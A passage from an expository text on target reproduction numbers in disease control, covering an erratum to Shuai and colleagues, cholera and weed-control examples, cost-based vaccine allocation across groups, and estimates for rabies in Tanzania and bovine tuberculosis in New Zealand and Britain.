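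James Watmough and John Moon asked about the definition, and Shuai and colleagues published an erratum in March 2015 that replaced the product with $K_S$. The old definition was correct for any entries within one row or one column, and for all the nonzero entries of several rows or columns, which includes every type-reproduction number. Most of the other results also held, because the calculations had used the right matrix and only its description was wrong. The proofs hold once $K_S$ replaces the product.

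The erratum also corrects some misprints, one of which matters for anyone who copied the formula. For a programme that reduces infection *within* both types, $k_{11}$ and $k_{22}$, the correct expression is

$$T_S=\frac{k_{11}+k_{22}+\sqrt{(k_{11}-k_{22})^2+4k_{11}k_{12}k_{21}k_{22}}}{2(1-k_{12}k_{21})},$$

provided that $k_{12}k_{21}<1$. The 2013 paper had a 1 where the 4 should be. For the farm the correct value is 1.66, so a 40% reduction within both species is enough, although neither reduction would work alone. The misprinted formula gives 27%.

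Shuai and colleagues apply the approach used for the fence to travel restrictions between regions. However many regions there are, restricting all travel can stop an infection only if no region can sustain it alone. In Brouwer's example of adults and children, an infected person in either group infects, on average, more than one other member of that group, so keeping the groups apart would slow the infection but could not stop it.

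### Targeted routes as walks through a network

The counting argument for crossings works in a system of any size. Draw each host type as a point and each nonzero entry $k_{ij}$ as an arrow from $j$ to $i$, labelled with its value. A chain of infection is then a walk along the arrows, and the product of the labels gives the expected number of cases at its end. The inverse in the definition of $T_S$ is again a series,

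$$(I-K+K_S)^{-1}=I+(K-K_S)+(K-K_S)^2+\cdots,$$

which adds up the walks of every length that avoid the targeted arrows. For a single target $k_{ij}$, the series covers all the ways of getting from $i$ to $j$ without the targeted arrow, and multiplying by $k_{ij}$ adds that arrow as the last step. So $T_{ij}$ is the sum over all closed walks that start at $i$ and return there along the targeted arrow, using it once. (The erratum added the requirement that this arrow come last. Without it, the same loop could count once for each possible starting point.)

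For infection among farm animals the sum begins

$$T_{11}=k_{11}+k_{21}k_{12}k_{11}+k_{21}k_{22}k_{12}k_{11}+(k_{21}k_{12})^2k_{11}+2\,k_{21}k_{22}k_{12}k_{21}k_{12}k_{11}+\cdots$$

The first term represents a direct farm-to-farm infection. In the second, the infection passes to a wild animal and back to a farm animal before a farm animal infects another. The last term shown has two trips to the wild and one wild-to-wild infection, which can happen on either trip, so the term includes a factor of 2.

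Listing infinitely many walks is awkward in a large network. Moon, Shuai and van den Driessche (2014), in *Walks And Cycles On A Digraph With Application To Population Dynamics*, wrote $T_{ij}$ in terms of cycles instead, of which there are finitely many. A cycle is a closed walk that visits no point twice. For every set of cycles with no point in common, the formula multiplies the labels. The products from sets that contain the targeted arrow go in the numerator, and the others go in the denominator. The sign alternates with the number of cycles in the set. For $T_{11}$, the denominator comes from the empty set (which counts as 1), the loop at type 2 and the cycle between the types, and equals $1-k_{22}-k_{12}k_{21}$. The numerator comes from the loop at type 1, alone and together with the loop at type 2, and equals $k_{11}-k_{11}k_{22}$, which gives the formula derived above.

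If the targeted arrows lead into different types, as with the fence, $T_S$ is the spectral radius of a small matrix whose entries come from the walks, rather than a single sum. For the fence, a crossing into the farm leads to 3 crossings out, and a crossing out leads to 1.67 crossings in. The product is 5, so the growth factor per crossing is $\sqrt5$.

Shuai and colleagues also remark that a target reproduction number might be rewritten as a type-reproduction number in a larger matrix that divides the types more finely. In the farm example, this would mean treating farm animals that caught the infection from wild animals as a separate type. $T$ for that type is 5, the number of crossings.

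### When the direction matters

With three or more types, an infection can go around a loop without retracing its steps, so $T_{ij}$ and $T_{ji}$ can differ. Shuai and colleagues prove that they are equal if every cycle has the same product of labels as its reverse. This always holds when no cycle includes more than two types. In the bluetongue model, for example, midges infect sheep and cattle, but sheep and cattle do not infect each other, so blocking infection from midges to sheep takes the same effort as blocking infection from sheep to midges.

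Their counterexample is a waterborne disease in two groups of people who share a water source. Take two villages, A (type 1) and B (type 2), and their river (type 3), with invented numbers:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0 & 1\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.4\\ 1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each infected person sheds one unit of bacteria into the river, and one unit infects 1 person in A and 0.4 in B. People from A also visit the market in B, where each infected visitor infects 0.5 people directly. There is no other direct transmission.

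Clean water for village A targets $k_{13}$, and latrines in village A target $k_{31}$. Clean water has $T_{13}=(1+0.5)/(1-0.4)=2.5$ and must prevent 60% of A's infections from the river. Latrines have $T_{31}=1/(1-0.4-0.5)=10$ and must keep 90% of A's bacteria out of the river. People in A can catch the disease only from the river, so clean water acts on every infection in A. With latrines, visitors from A can still infect people in B at the market. People in B then contaminate the river, which infects people in A.

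If both villages take part, clean water targets the whole column for the river and latrines target the whole row. Each measure therefore has $T=1.9$ and needs the same 47% reduction.

### More targets, smaller reductions

The values for the farm example fall into a pattern.

| Routes reduced | $T$ | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.3 | more than 23% |
| Within both species | 1.66 | more than 40% |
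| All routes into farm animals | 1.8 | more than 44% |
| Both routes between species | 2.24 | more than 55% |
| Wild to farm only | 5 | more than 80% |
| Farm to farm only | undefined | no reduction is enough |
| Wild to wild only | undefined | no reduction is enough |

Adding routes to a programme lowers the reduction it needs. Shuai and colleagues prove that for any irreducible $K$ with $R_0$ above 1, the larger set of targets has the smaller $T$ when one set contains the other. The earlier result that $R_0$ is below $T$ under the same condition is the case in which the larger set is all of $K$.

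Dividing the targeted entries by $T$ brings the growth factor to exactly 1, whichever entries are targeted. Suppose the broader programme's $T$ were at least as large as the narrower one's. The broader programme would then divide the shared entries by at least as much and also shrink some others, so its growth factor would be lower. But both growth factors are 1, so the broader programme must have the smaller $T$.

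The theorem does not rank two programmes if neither contains the other, such as the fence and separation within both species. If $R_0$ is below 1, the order reverses, and $1/T$ is the factor by which the targeted entries can grow before the infection can take off. For example, halving every entry of the farm matrix gives an $R_0$ of 0.65. All routes together could then grow by a factor of 1.5, or infection from wild to farm animals alone by a factor of 5.2.

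Irreducibility makes the inequality strict. *The Basic Reproduction Number for Bounded Linear Operators on Ordered Banach Spaces* (2026) quotes a version, due to Li and Schneider, that holds for every nonnegative matrix but allows $T$ to equal the growth factor. The two are equal, for instance, when a programme targets every route except those into a dead-end host, because those routes contribute nothing to growth. The paper also discusses Thieme's 2009 extension to more general operators, which can describe a continuous range of types such as exact ages. There, $T$ still equals 1 exactly when the growth factor does, but the theorem no longer guarantees that one bounds the other.

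Broad control needs a smaller percentage reduction but can still cost more, because the percentages are fractions of different things. For host types, multiplying by group size makes the percentages easier to compare, and it reversed the ranking for the high-risk women in the earlier example. Routes have no such common measure. Suppose that preventing one percentage point of the crossings in one direction costs one unit of money. Blocking only crossings from wild to farm then costs 80 units. Blocking both directions needs a smaller reduction, 55%, but each direction must be paid for separately, which brings the cost to 111 units. If one fence blocks both directions for the price of one, the cost is 55 units and the broader programme is cheaper. $T$ is the same in both cases, so a comparison needs the costs as a separate input, which Lewis and colleagues later added.

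### Cholera

People catch cholera from each other and from water that infected people have contaminated, and in some models the bacteria also multiply in the water. With infected people as type 1 and bacteria in the water as type 2, Shuai and colleagues use the matrix

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}\beta S_0/d & \lambda S_0/\delta\\ \xi/d & b/\delta\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $S_0$ is the number of susceptible people, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the transmission coefficients for contact and for water, and $\xi$ is the rate at which an infected person sheds bacteria. Infected people stop being infectious at rate $d$. The bacteria disappear from the water at rate $\delta$ and multiply there at rate $b$.

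Suppose that these rates give

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.05\\ 10 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 10 is large only because of the unit used to measure bacteria. A unit ten times as large would change it to 1 and the 0.05 to 0.5. These two entries affect $R_0$ only through their product, $k_{12}k_{21}=0.5$, so $R_0$ is 1.21 with either unit.

| Measure | Entries reduced | Condition | $T$ | Reduction needed |
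|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | $k_{11}$, $k_{12}$ | $k_{22}<1$ | 1.65 | more than 39% |
| Clean drinking water | $k_{12}$ | $k_{11}<1$, $k_{22}<1$ | 2.08 | more than 52% |
| Safe disposal of faeces | $k_{21}$ | $k_{11}<1$, $k_{22}<1$ | 2.08 | more than 52% |
| Isolation of patients | $k_{11}$ | $k_{22}+k_{12}k_{21}<1$ | undefined | no reduction is enough |
| Slowing bacterial growth in the water | $k_{22}$ | $k_{11}+k_{12}k_{21}<1$ | 3.6 | more than 72% |

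Isolation fails because the sum in its condition is 1.1. Even if no patient infected another person directly, the disease would grow by 7% per generation through the water. This assumes that isolated patients still contaminate the common supply. A ward with its own safe latrines would reduce $k_{21}$ along with $k_{11}$, which is the whole first column, so isolation would then need the same 39% as vaccination.

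The amount of water treatment needed also depends on what the treatment does. In the table, it only slows the growth of the bacteria. Van den Driessche instead describes it as raising the rate at which bacteria disappear, $\delta$, which appears in both entries of the second column. $T$ for that column is $0.6+0.5/(1-0.4)=1.43$, so raising $\delta$ by a little more than 43% is enough to stop the spread.

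If the bacteria multiply faster than they disappear, with $k_{22}=1.1$ and everything else unchanged, the water becomes a reservoir. Vaccination, clean drinking water and safe disposal of faeces can then no longer eliminate the infection, however thorough they are. Slowing bacterial growth can still eliminate it, because the condition for that strategy does not contain $b$. $T_{22}$ rises to 6.6, and the reduction needed rises to 85%.

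Estimates from a real outbreak can rule out most single measures. For the 2006 outbreak in Angola, van den Driessche gives 1.05 new cases per case by direct contact and 4.84 through the water, in a model without bacterial growth. Hygiene or isolation aimed at direct contact cannot succeed alone, since each case would still cause 4.84 more through the water. Clean water alone also falls slightly short. Van den Driessche's formula for the share of people who need it gives 101%, because direct contact is just enough to sustain the disease on its own. $T$ for people is 5.89, so vaccination would have to prevent 83% of infections, but van den Driessche puts the effectiveness of the vaccines of the time at 50 to 60%. If better hygiene halved direct transmission, clean water could stop the disease by preventing 90% of infections from the water.

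## Partial control and the cost of acting on one class or two, 2019 to 2025

Few programmes can reach every host of a type, and all have limited budgets. In 2019 Lewis and colleagues adapted the target reproduction number to account for both limits. They allowed a programme to target only part of a matrix entry, and they added costs to work out when acting on one group of hosts is cheaper than acting on two.

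### Targeting part of an entry

The matrix is split as $A=B+C$, where $C$ holds everything the programme can change and $B$ holds the rest. The 2013 definition assigned each entry wholly to $B$ or $C$, but Lewis and colleagues let an entry be split between them, so that $a_{ij}=b_{ij}+c_{ij}$. The target reproduction number $T_C$ is still the spectral radius of $C(I-B)^{-1}$ and requires $\rho(B)<1$. The earlier proof that dividing $C$ by $T_C$ brings the growth factor to exactly 1 needs no change.

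Return to the farm example and suppose that vaccinators can reach only registered farms, which hold 60% of the farm animals. Registered and unregistered animals are alike in every other way. The first row of the matrix then splits 60 to 40:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.48 & 0.30\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.32 & 0.20\\ 0.6 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

This gives $T_C=3.86$, so the programme has to protect more than 74% of the registered animals. That is 44% of all farm animals, the same share as before, but now they must all be on registered farms. If registered farms held less than 44% of the animals, $\rho(B)$ would be above 1 and even complete vaccination on those farms would not stop the spread.

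### Several values of R0, and a weed

Splitting the matrix also explains how one disease can have several correct values of $R_0$. In the cholera example, $R_0$ was 1.21 when the growth of bacteria in the water counted as new infection. If a modeller instead treats that growth as prolonging existing contamination, the next-generation method gives 1.34. Lewis and colleagues prove that such an alternative $R_0$ is a target reproduction number of the first matrix, here for a programme that reduces everything except bacterial growth. That programme needs a 25% reduction, while one that also reduces bacterial growth needs 18%.

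Ecologists use a similar pair of numbers. The entries of a population's *projection matrix* $P$ give the number of individuals in each life stage next year per individual in each stage now, and its spectral radius $\lambda$ is the yearly growth factor. Ecologists also split $P$ into $U+F$, where $U$ covers survival and movement between stages and $F$ covers births. The *net reproductive value* $\rho(F(I-U)^{-1})$ is the expected number of offspring over a lifetime. It equals $T_C$ with $C=F$, so it gives the effort needed to stop growth by reducing births alone. Partial entries matter here because an animal in the first stage may both survive in that stage and have young that start in it. The top left entry is then the sum of a survival term and a birth term, and reducing births lowers only the second.

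For an endangered species, the same numbers measure how much survival or reproduction must rise to stop the decline. Lewis and colleagues use a model of salmon in which eggs become fry, then juveniles, then adults that lay eggs. In an invented example, the net reproductive value is 0.8 and half of the adults survive each year. Raising either the number of eggs per adult or the share of eggs that hatch by 25% would stop the decline, since every life cycle passes through both steps once. Raising adult survival by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6, would also be enough, and a smaller catch might achieve that.

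Their main ecological example is scentless chamomile, an invasive weed of North American farmland. Its stages are seeds in the ground (1), rosettes (2) and flowering plants (3):

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}a_{11} & 0 & a_{13}\\ a_{21} & 0 & a_{23}\\ a_{31} & a_{32} & a_{33}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Seed weevils reduce seed production, which is the third column. Gall midges reduce plant growth, which is $a_{21}$, $a_{31}$ and $a_{32}$. For the weevils alone,

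$$T_3=a_{33}+\left(a_{23}a_{32}+\frac{a_{13}a_{31}}{1-a_{11}}\right)+\frac{a_{13}a_{21}a_{32}}{1-a_{11}}.$$

Each term represents a way for one flowering plant to produce another. In the first, a seed grows into a flowering plant within the year. In the bracket, the plant produces either a rosette that flowers later or a seed that stays in the ground and then grows directly into a flowering plant. In the last term, a buried seed becomes a rosette before flowering. The factor $1/(1-a_{11})$ appears because a seed can stay in the ground for more than one year.

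Now use both insects. If the weevils divide seed production by $\tau$ and the midges divide growth by $\sigma$, the bracket shrinks by $\sigma$ and the last term by $\sigma^2$, because it includes two growth steps. The weed stops spreading when what is left equals $\tau$. For an illustration, Lewis and colleagues set $a_{33}$, the bracket and the last term all to 1, which gives

$$\tau=1+\frac1\sigma+\frac1{\sigma^2}.$$

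Weevils alone would have to divide seed production by 3. Midges alone could not succeed, because flowering plants already replace themselves within the year. The illustration measures cost as $(\tau-1)+(\sigma-1)$, where $\tau$ is the factor dividing seed production and $\sigma$ the factor dividing growth. The lowest-cost combination is $\tau=2.09$ (a 52% cut in seed production) and $\sigma=1.52$ (a 34% cut in growth). Its cost is 1.61, compared with 2 for weevils alone.

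That result depends partly on the cost function. Dividing seed production by 2 costs one unit, but dividing it by 10 costs nine. The last few per cent of reduction are therefore very expensive, which makes splitting the control between two classes look attractive. Lewis and colleagues chose a different function for vaccination.

### One group or two

Take two groups of people with the next-generation matrix $A$, and suppose that neither can sustain the infection alone. Vaccinating a fraction $p_1$ of group 1 and $p_2$ of group 2 costs

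$$D=d_1p_1+d_2p_2.$$

Here $d_1$ is the cost of vaccinating all of group 1, so a larger group has a larger $d_1$ at the same price per dose. Each additional percentage point costs the same as the one before. The unvaccinated shares are $x=1-p_1$ and $y=1-p_2$, and the infection is exactly at its threshold when

$$a_{11}x+a_{22}y+(a_{12}a_{21}-a_{11}a_{22})\,xy=1.$$

Without the $xy$ term, this would be a straight line, and coverage in one group could always be traded for coverage in the other at the same rate. The sign of that term therefore determines whether mixing helps.

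If between-group spread dominates, with $a_{12}a_{21}$ above $a_{11}a_{22}$, the cheapest programme vaccinates only one group: group 1 if $d_1(1-1/T_1)$ is less than $d_2(1-1/T_2)$, and group 2 if it is more. For example, in a host-vector system with $a_{12}a_{21}=4$, stopping spread requires protecting either 75% of people alone or 50% of both people and mosquitoes, a total of 100 percentage points of coverage. Combining the two measures wastes some effort because each prevents some infections that the other would have blocked.

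If within-group spread dominates, a mix can win. Protecting one group does little about the chains inside the other, and the further the programme goes in a single group, the less each additional dose achieves. The mix is cheapest when the cost ratio lies in the range

$$\frac{(a_{22}-\Delta)^2}{a_{12}a_{21}}<\frac{d_2}{d_1}<\frac{a_{12}a_{21}}{(a_{11}-\Delta)^2},\qquad \Delta=a_{11}a_{22}-a_{12}a_{21}.$$

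Outside this range it is again best to put everything into one group.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have an $R_0$ of 1.1, so protecting 9.1% of each group is enough, or 18.2% if the two percentages are added. In the first, between-group spread dominates and $T$ is $0.5+0.36/0.5=1.22$ for either group. Protecting 18.0% of one group is enough, so at equal unit cost one group is cheaper. In the second, $T$ is $0.6+0.25/0.4=1.225$, one group needs 18.4%, and the mix is cheaper. (The authors' manuscript prints $T$ as about 1.11 for the second matrix, but that does not follow from their formula. It would mean that one group needs only 9.9%, which would make acting on one group far cheaper and contradict the theorem.)

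The theorem gives the right ranking in both examples, but an authority that ignored it would waste only about a fifth of a percentage point of coverage. The choice matters more for some other matrices with the same $R_0$.

| Within each group | Between groups | $T$ for one group | One group alone | Both groups, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 17.4% | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 18.0% | 18.2% |
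| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.22 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.225 | 18.4% | 18.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | undefined | no share is enough | 18.2% |

With so small an $R_0$, acting on one group alone never saves much compared with acting on both, but it can cost much more when the groups have little contact. Less contact also widens the range of cost ratios $d_2/d_1$ for which acting on both is cheapest. With a within-group value of 0.6 and a between-group value of 0.5, that range is only 0.96 to 1.04, so a 5% difference in cost is enough to make one group the better target. With 0.9 and 0.2, the range is 0.42 to 2.37.

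The theorem does not apply when both groups are reservoirs, because a programme must then include both regardless of price. The threshold equation still shows how to divide the effort between them. In Brouwer's example of adults and children, the cheapest division at equal unit cost is 47% of adults and 52% of children, which is only slightly cheaper than half of each.

The assumption of constant unit costs matters much more than these refinements. Under the weed's cost function, controlling one group in the host-vector system (a division by 4) costs 3 units, while controlling both (a division by 2 each) costs 1 unit each, or 2 in total, so the ranking reverses. Lewis and colleagues first conclude that malaria programmes should put all their resources into either people or mosquitoes, then concede that costs probably rise as coverage nears its limit and that it may be better to target both.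 Costs probably do rise in practice (the last unvaccinated people, for example, are usually the hardest to find), so the advice to choose one group looks weak unless a programme has measured its costs.

### Many groups

With more than two groups, there are many more ways to divide a budget. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2025), in *Optimal vaccination strategies for an heterogeneous SIS model*, study the trade-off between the cost of a programme and the growth factor that remains. Their model assumes that people who recover can catch the infection again and that the vaccine is perfect. The *Pareto frontier* is the curve showing the lowest growth factor that any allocation can reach for each budget. They prove that a best allocation always exists and that, when every vaccination costs the same, the frontier is continuous, so a slightly larger budget never produces a sudden jump in the lowest achievable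 growth factor.

An authority might prefer to minimise the number of people infected in the long run instead of the growth factor. The best allocations for these two aims can differ while the infection persists. But the cheapest allocation that just eliminates the infection is the same for both, because in this model the infection persists exactly when the growth factor is above 1.

The two-group rule has a partial counterpart here. The quantity $a_{11}a_{22}-a_{12}a_{21}$ is the product of the two eigenvalues, so its sign is the sign of the smaller one. When that is positive, the growth factor is a *convex* function of the unvaccinated shares: an average of two allocations never does worse than the average of their growth factors, which favours mixing. When it is negative, the function is *concave* and the inequality points the other way. Hill and Longini conjectured that the signs of the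 eigenvalues settle the matter for any number of groups, with convexity if none is negative and concavity if only one is positive. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2022), in *The effective reproduction number*, disproved this with matrices such as

$$\begin{pmatrix}16 & 12 & 11\\ 1 & 12 & 12\\ 8 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All three eigenvalues are positive (about 24.8, 2.9 and 1.3), yet mixing does not always help. If group 2 is completely protected, the within-group product for groups 1 and 3 is $16\times1=16$ and the between-group product is $11\times8=88$, so concentrating protection is better than mixing it across those two groups.

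The conjecture holds if there are positive weights $w_i$ with $w_ik_{ij}=w_jk_{ji}$ for every pair. For an irreducible matrix, this is equivalent to every cycle having the same product as its reverse, the condition that also made the two directions of a route equally hard to block. The condition holds whenever contacts are mutual, even if groups differ in how easily they catch the infection, how infectious they are and how fast they recover. It can fail when infection flows around a loop, as with the two villages and their river.

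The growth factor is linear on the boundary between the two cases. This happens when new infections are split among the groups in the same proportions whichever group causes them. Group $i$ then contributes exactly $k_{ii}$ to $R_0$, and the best programme covers the groups in order of their contribution per unit of cost, starting with the highest. *Optimizing vaccine allocation in an age-structured SIR model* (2026) shows that a similarly simple rule achieves a different aim, saving the most people, in a model where recovered people stay immune. The best allocation there vaccinates everyone whose ratio of transmission rate to recovery rate is above a cut-off.

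In general, the best order for vaccinating groups depends on who mixes with whom. *Optimal vaccination* (Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt, 2021) compares populations where people mix more within their own group with those where they mix more with other groups. In this model, the best allocations for one are the worst for the other. Both call for vaccinating the people with the most contacts first, but those people are in the largest groups when mixing is mostly within groups and in the smallest when it is mostly between them. The 2025 paper has an extreme version in which infection passes only between groups, and there are infinitely many groups, making up a half, a quarter, an eighth of the population and so on. Vaccinating the smallest groups first, until only the largest is left, ends all transmission with half of the population vaccinated.

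When everyone has the same number of contacts, counting contacts doesn't help in choosing whom to protect. Delmas and colleagues show that equal coverage is then the best allocation if the growth factor is convex and the worst if it is concave. It is also the worst on a ring where each group infects only the next. In a ring of four equal-sized groups where each case infects two people in the next group, equal coverage has to reach 50% of the population to stop spread. For a single group, $T$ is $2^4=16$, so protecting 94% of that group, or 23% of the population, is enough.

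Letting each group infect both of its neighbours makes the problem much harder. Delmas and colleagues found numerically that on such a ring the best allocation for a small budget need not be part of the best one for a larger budget. Suppose a ring has twelve groups, each case infects 0.9 people in each neighbouring group, and a programme can protect only whole groups. With enough vaccine for three groups, the best choice is to space them evenly, which leaves three segments of three groups each and a growth factor of 1.27. With enough for four, even spacing leaves four pairs and a growth factor of 0.9. But if the programme has already vaccinated the best three, adding a fourth leaves at least two segments of three, and the growth factor stays at 1.27. To bring it down to 0.9 or lower, the programme has to vaccinate three more groups, six in total. Doses cannot be taken back, so a programme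 that expects more vaccine later may do better to accept a worse result at first.

Delmas and colleagues cite a proof that choosing which individual points to remove from a network to reduce its spectral radius as much as possible is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their own framework allows a programme to protect any fraction of a group, which guarantees that a best allocation exists, although it may still be hard to find.

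Merging groups can make the search smaller. Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt (2025) prove in *Equivalence by coupling for heterogeneous SIS models* that the frontier stays the same when a model omits any feature that has no effect on transmission, recovery or the cost of vaccination. But if registered and unregistered farm animals spread the infection identically and one kind is cheaper to vaccinate, a model that merges them will miss the cheapest programme.

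The entries of $K$ also have to be estimated from data. *Topological properties of the effective reproduction number in an heterogeneous SIS model* (Delmas, Dronnier and Zitt, 2025) gives conditions under which the growth factor calculated from estimates approaches the true one, for every allocation at once, as the estimates improve. With any finite amount of data, the ranking of two nearly equal options remains uncertain. In the first example of Lewis and colleagues, errors of a little over 0.05 in each entry could reverse the ranking of vaccinating one group and vaccinating two, although the wrong choice would then waste very little vaccine.

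## From formula to field: real diseases and large populations

Calculating $T$ for a real disease requires knowing which hosts infect which, and how often. In New Zealand, just identifying the hosts of bovine tuberculosis took a long time. *Wild Animal Tuberculosis* recounts that the country began voluntary testing of dairy cattle in 1941 and made testing and slaughter compulsory in 1961. When progress stalled, the discovery of infected wildlife offered an explanation. Researchers found the disease in 14 species but identified only three that could maintain it: cattle, farmed deer and the brushtail possum, an Australian marsupial that traders had brought in for its fur. If possums can maintain the disease unaided, they are a reservoir in the sense of Roberts and Heesterbeek. In that case $T$ for cattle is undefined, and slaughter on farms could not have eliminated the disease by itself.

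The authorities went on testing cattle and deer, but they also reduced possum numbers over wide areas. According to *Mycobacterium bovis*, possums are the only infected wild species they targeted this way. The number of infected herds fell from a peak of 1,698, and Sinclair, New and Neill (2023), in *Bovine TB in New Zealand*, describe enough success for the country to adopt the aim of eradication by 2055. This is consistent with possums being a reservoir, but it does not test any particular value of $T$, because the programme acted on livestock and possums at the same time. *Are predictions of bovine tuberculosis-infected herds unbiased and precise?* adds that model predictions about the disease in possums have largely gone untested.

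### Rabies in Tanzania

Estimates of every entry of $K$ exist for rabies in two districts of northern Tanzania, Serengeti and Ngorongoro. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* (Fitzpatrick, Hampson and colleagues, 2012) examined whether vaccinating dogs could control the disease where wild carnivores also spread it. Field teams had traced the contacts of every rabies case they detected from 2002 to 2006. They recorded 778 suspected cases in dogs and 92 in other animals in Serengeti, but only 107 and 24 in Ngorongoro.

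The researchers often could not establish from interviews with villagers which animal had bitten which, especially when the biter was wild. They therefore used dates and locations to build 1,000 possible transmission trees, and estimated the entries from all of them. They corrected for dogs that were already vaccinated, and left out rabid dogs that people had killed or tied up, because these had less time to bite. Dogs are type 1 and all other carnivores are type 2. Brackets give 95% intervals.

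| | Ngorongoro | Serengeti |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to dog, $k_{11}$ | 1.16 (0.85–1.54) | 1.09 (0.98–1.21) |
| Other to dog, $k_{12}$ | 0.49 (0.23–0.84) | 0.95 (0.71–1.21) |
| Dog to other, $k_{21}$ | 0.13 (0.05–0.27) | 0.09 (0.06–0.13) |
| Other to other, $k_{22}$ | 0.39 (0.20–0.67) | 0.23 (0.13–0.35) |
| $R_0$ | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| $T$ for dogs | 1.29 (0.96–1.69) | 1.21 (1.08–1.35) |
| Dogs to protect at all times | 23% | 17% |
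| The same, for 95% confidence | 39% | 25% |

The intervals for $k_{22}$ lie well below 1, so wildlife is not a reservoir and $T$ for dogs is finite. Dogs can probably sustain rabies by themselves, so vaccinating only wild animals would probably fail. Wildlife still raises the share of Serengeti's dogs that need protection, from 8% with dog-to-dog infection alone to the 17% in the table.

Merging all the other species into one type does not affect the analysis of dog vaccination as long as the average describes them fairly. The average could be 0.39 even if one species sustained rabies by itself. There were too few wild cases to detect such a species, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues give the small samples as one reason for not dividing the wildlife further.

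In practice, vaccinators visit once a year, and coverage falls by a factor of about 1.7 between visits as vaccinated dogs die and unvaccinated puppies are born. For 95% confidence, an annual campaign therefore has to reach 67% of dogs in Ngorongoro and 42% in Serengeti. Both figures are below the World Health Organization's 70% target, but the researchers advise against lowering it because rabid dogs keep arriving from neighbouring areas.

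The formula for $T$ supports that advice. Constant coverage of 30% in Ngorongoro would lower $T$ from 1.29 to 0.90, which is enough to prevent a lasting epidemic. Each rabid dog that arrives would still lead to about 10 dog cases, including its own. At 60% coverage, it would lead to about 2.

Dog vaccination eliminated canine rabies from western Europe and the United States, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite successful campaigns in Tanzania. These successes are consistent with a finite $T$ for dogs, but they can hardly confirm a threshold as low as 17%, since campaigns that follow the official target aim for much higher coverage. Estimates from small samples also change a lot. A study in Kenya estimated $R_0$ for dog rabies at 2.44 from 44 cases, and a later analysis of the same epidemic reduced this to 1.72, which lowers the required coverage under the uniform rule from 59% to 42%.

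### Tuberculosis in British cattle and badgers

In Britain, the wild host of bovine tuberculosis is the badger, and the estimates are much less reassuring. Brooks-Pollock and Wood (2015), in *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers*, began with published reproduction numbers for each species, which ranged from 1.01 to 4.9 for cattle and from about 1.03 to 1.35 for badgers. They point out that a number estimated from cattle alone is a type-reproduction number, because some of the infections that seem to pass from cow to cow will have gone through badgers on the way.

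If $T$ is finite and above 1 for both species, neither can sustain the disease alone. The two-type formula then gives

$$\frac{T_1-1}{T_2-1}=\frac{1-k_{11}}{1-k_{22}},$$

so the species with the *larger* $T$ has *less* spread of its own. The invented farm example behaves in this way: $T$ is 1.8 for farm animals and 2.2 for wild ones, although farm animals infect more of their own kind. Anyone who takes the larger $T$ as a sign of the main source will pick the wrong species.

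Brooks-Pollock and Wood estimated the entries from a large randomised trial of badger culling, with cattle as type 1 and badgers as type 2. An earlier analysis of the trial had attributed 52% of cattle infections to badgers, 5.7% directly and the rest through later spread between cattle. From these shares, they calculated that $k_{11}$ is 0.94 (0.75–0.99) and $k_{12}$ is 0.049 (0–0.12).

For the other two entries they turned to an accident of history. In 2001, an epidemic of foot and mouth disease interrupted the testing of cattle for tuberculosis, and infection in badgers doubled. In their simulations, such a rise was most likely if $k_{22}$ is below 1 and $k_{21}$ below 0.2. (The calculation from the trial assumes that cattle never infect badgers, which the events of 2001 contradict, so all four values are rough.)

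These estimates put the system very close to its threshold. In a *Corrigendum* to their review of the disease in Britain and Ireland, Allen, Skuce and Byrne (2019) cite similar estimates of 1.1 for cattle, 1.03 to 1.19 for badgers and about 0.05 between species. They conclude that a little extra effort might be enough to drive the disease to extinction.

How hopeful this is depends on what the numbers measure. If 1.1 is $T$ for cattle, reducing infections of cattle by 9% is enough to stop the spread. But if 1.1 is the number of other cattle that one infected cow infects directly, then cattle are a reservoir. If the badger figure means the same, badgers are one too, and control has to cover both species. With 1.1 within each species and 0.05 between them, $R_0$ is 1.15, and transmission by every route has to fall by 13%. Both percentages are small, but a programme for cattle alone can succeed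 only under the first reading.

Brooks-Pollock and Wood conclude that control among cattle is essential. In herds where many animals are infected, $k_{11}$ is probably above 1, so no programme for badgers can eliminate the disease there. Where $k_{11}$ is 0.94, a badger programme helps, but slowly. In one simulation, reducing badger-to-badger infection from 0.6 to zero shortened the time to eradication in cattle from 92 years to 64. An authority can use a threshold to predict whether an infection will disappear, but not how long that will take.

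### When the residual growth factor is close to 1

Brooks-Pollock and Wood could only place badger-to-badger infection, $k_{22}$, between 0.1 and 0.99. This matters because $T$ for cattle is $k_{11} + k_{12}k_{21}/(1-k_{22})$, where $k_{12}k_{21}$ is the round trip. An error in $k_{11}$ changes $T$ by the same amount. A small error in $k_{22}$ is multiplied by $k_{12}k_{21}/(1-k_{22})^2$, which grows without bound as $k_{22}$ approaches 1. The table compares the farm example, where $k_{11}$ is 0.8 and the round trip is 0.3, with British cattle, taking $k_{11}$ as 0.94 and the round trip as $0.05\times0.2=0.01$.

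| $k_{22}$ | $T$, farm animals | Reduction needed | $T$, British cattle | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3 | more than 57% | 0.99 | none |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | more than 74% | 1.04 | more than 4% |
| 0.95 | 6.8 | more than 85% | 1.14 | more than 12% |
| 0.99 | 30.8 | more than 97% | 1.94 | more than 48% |
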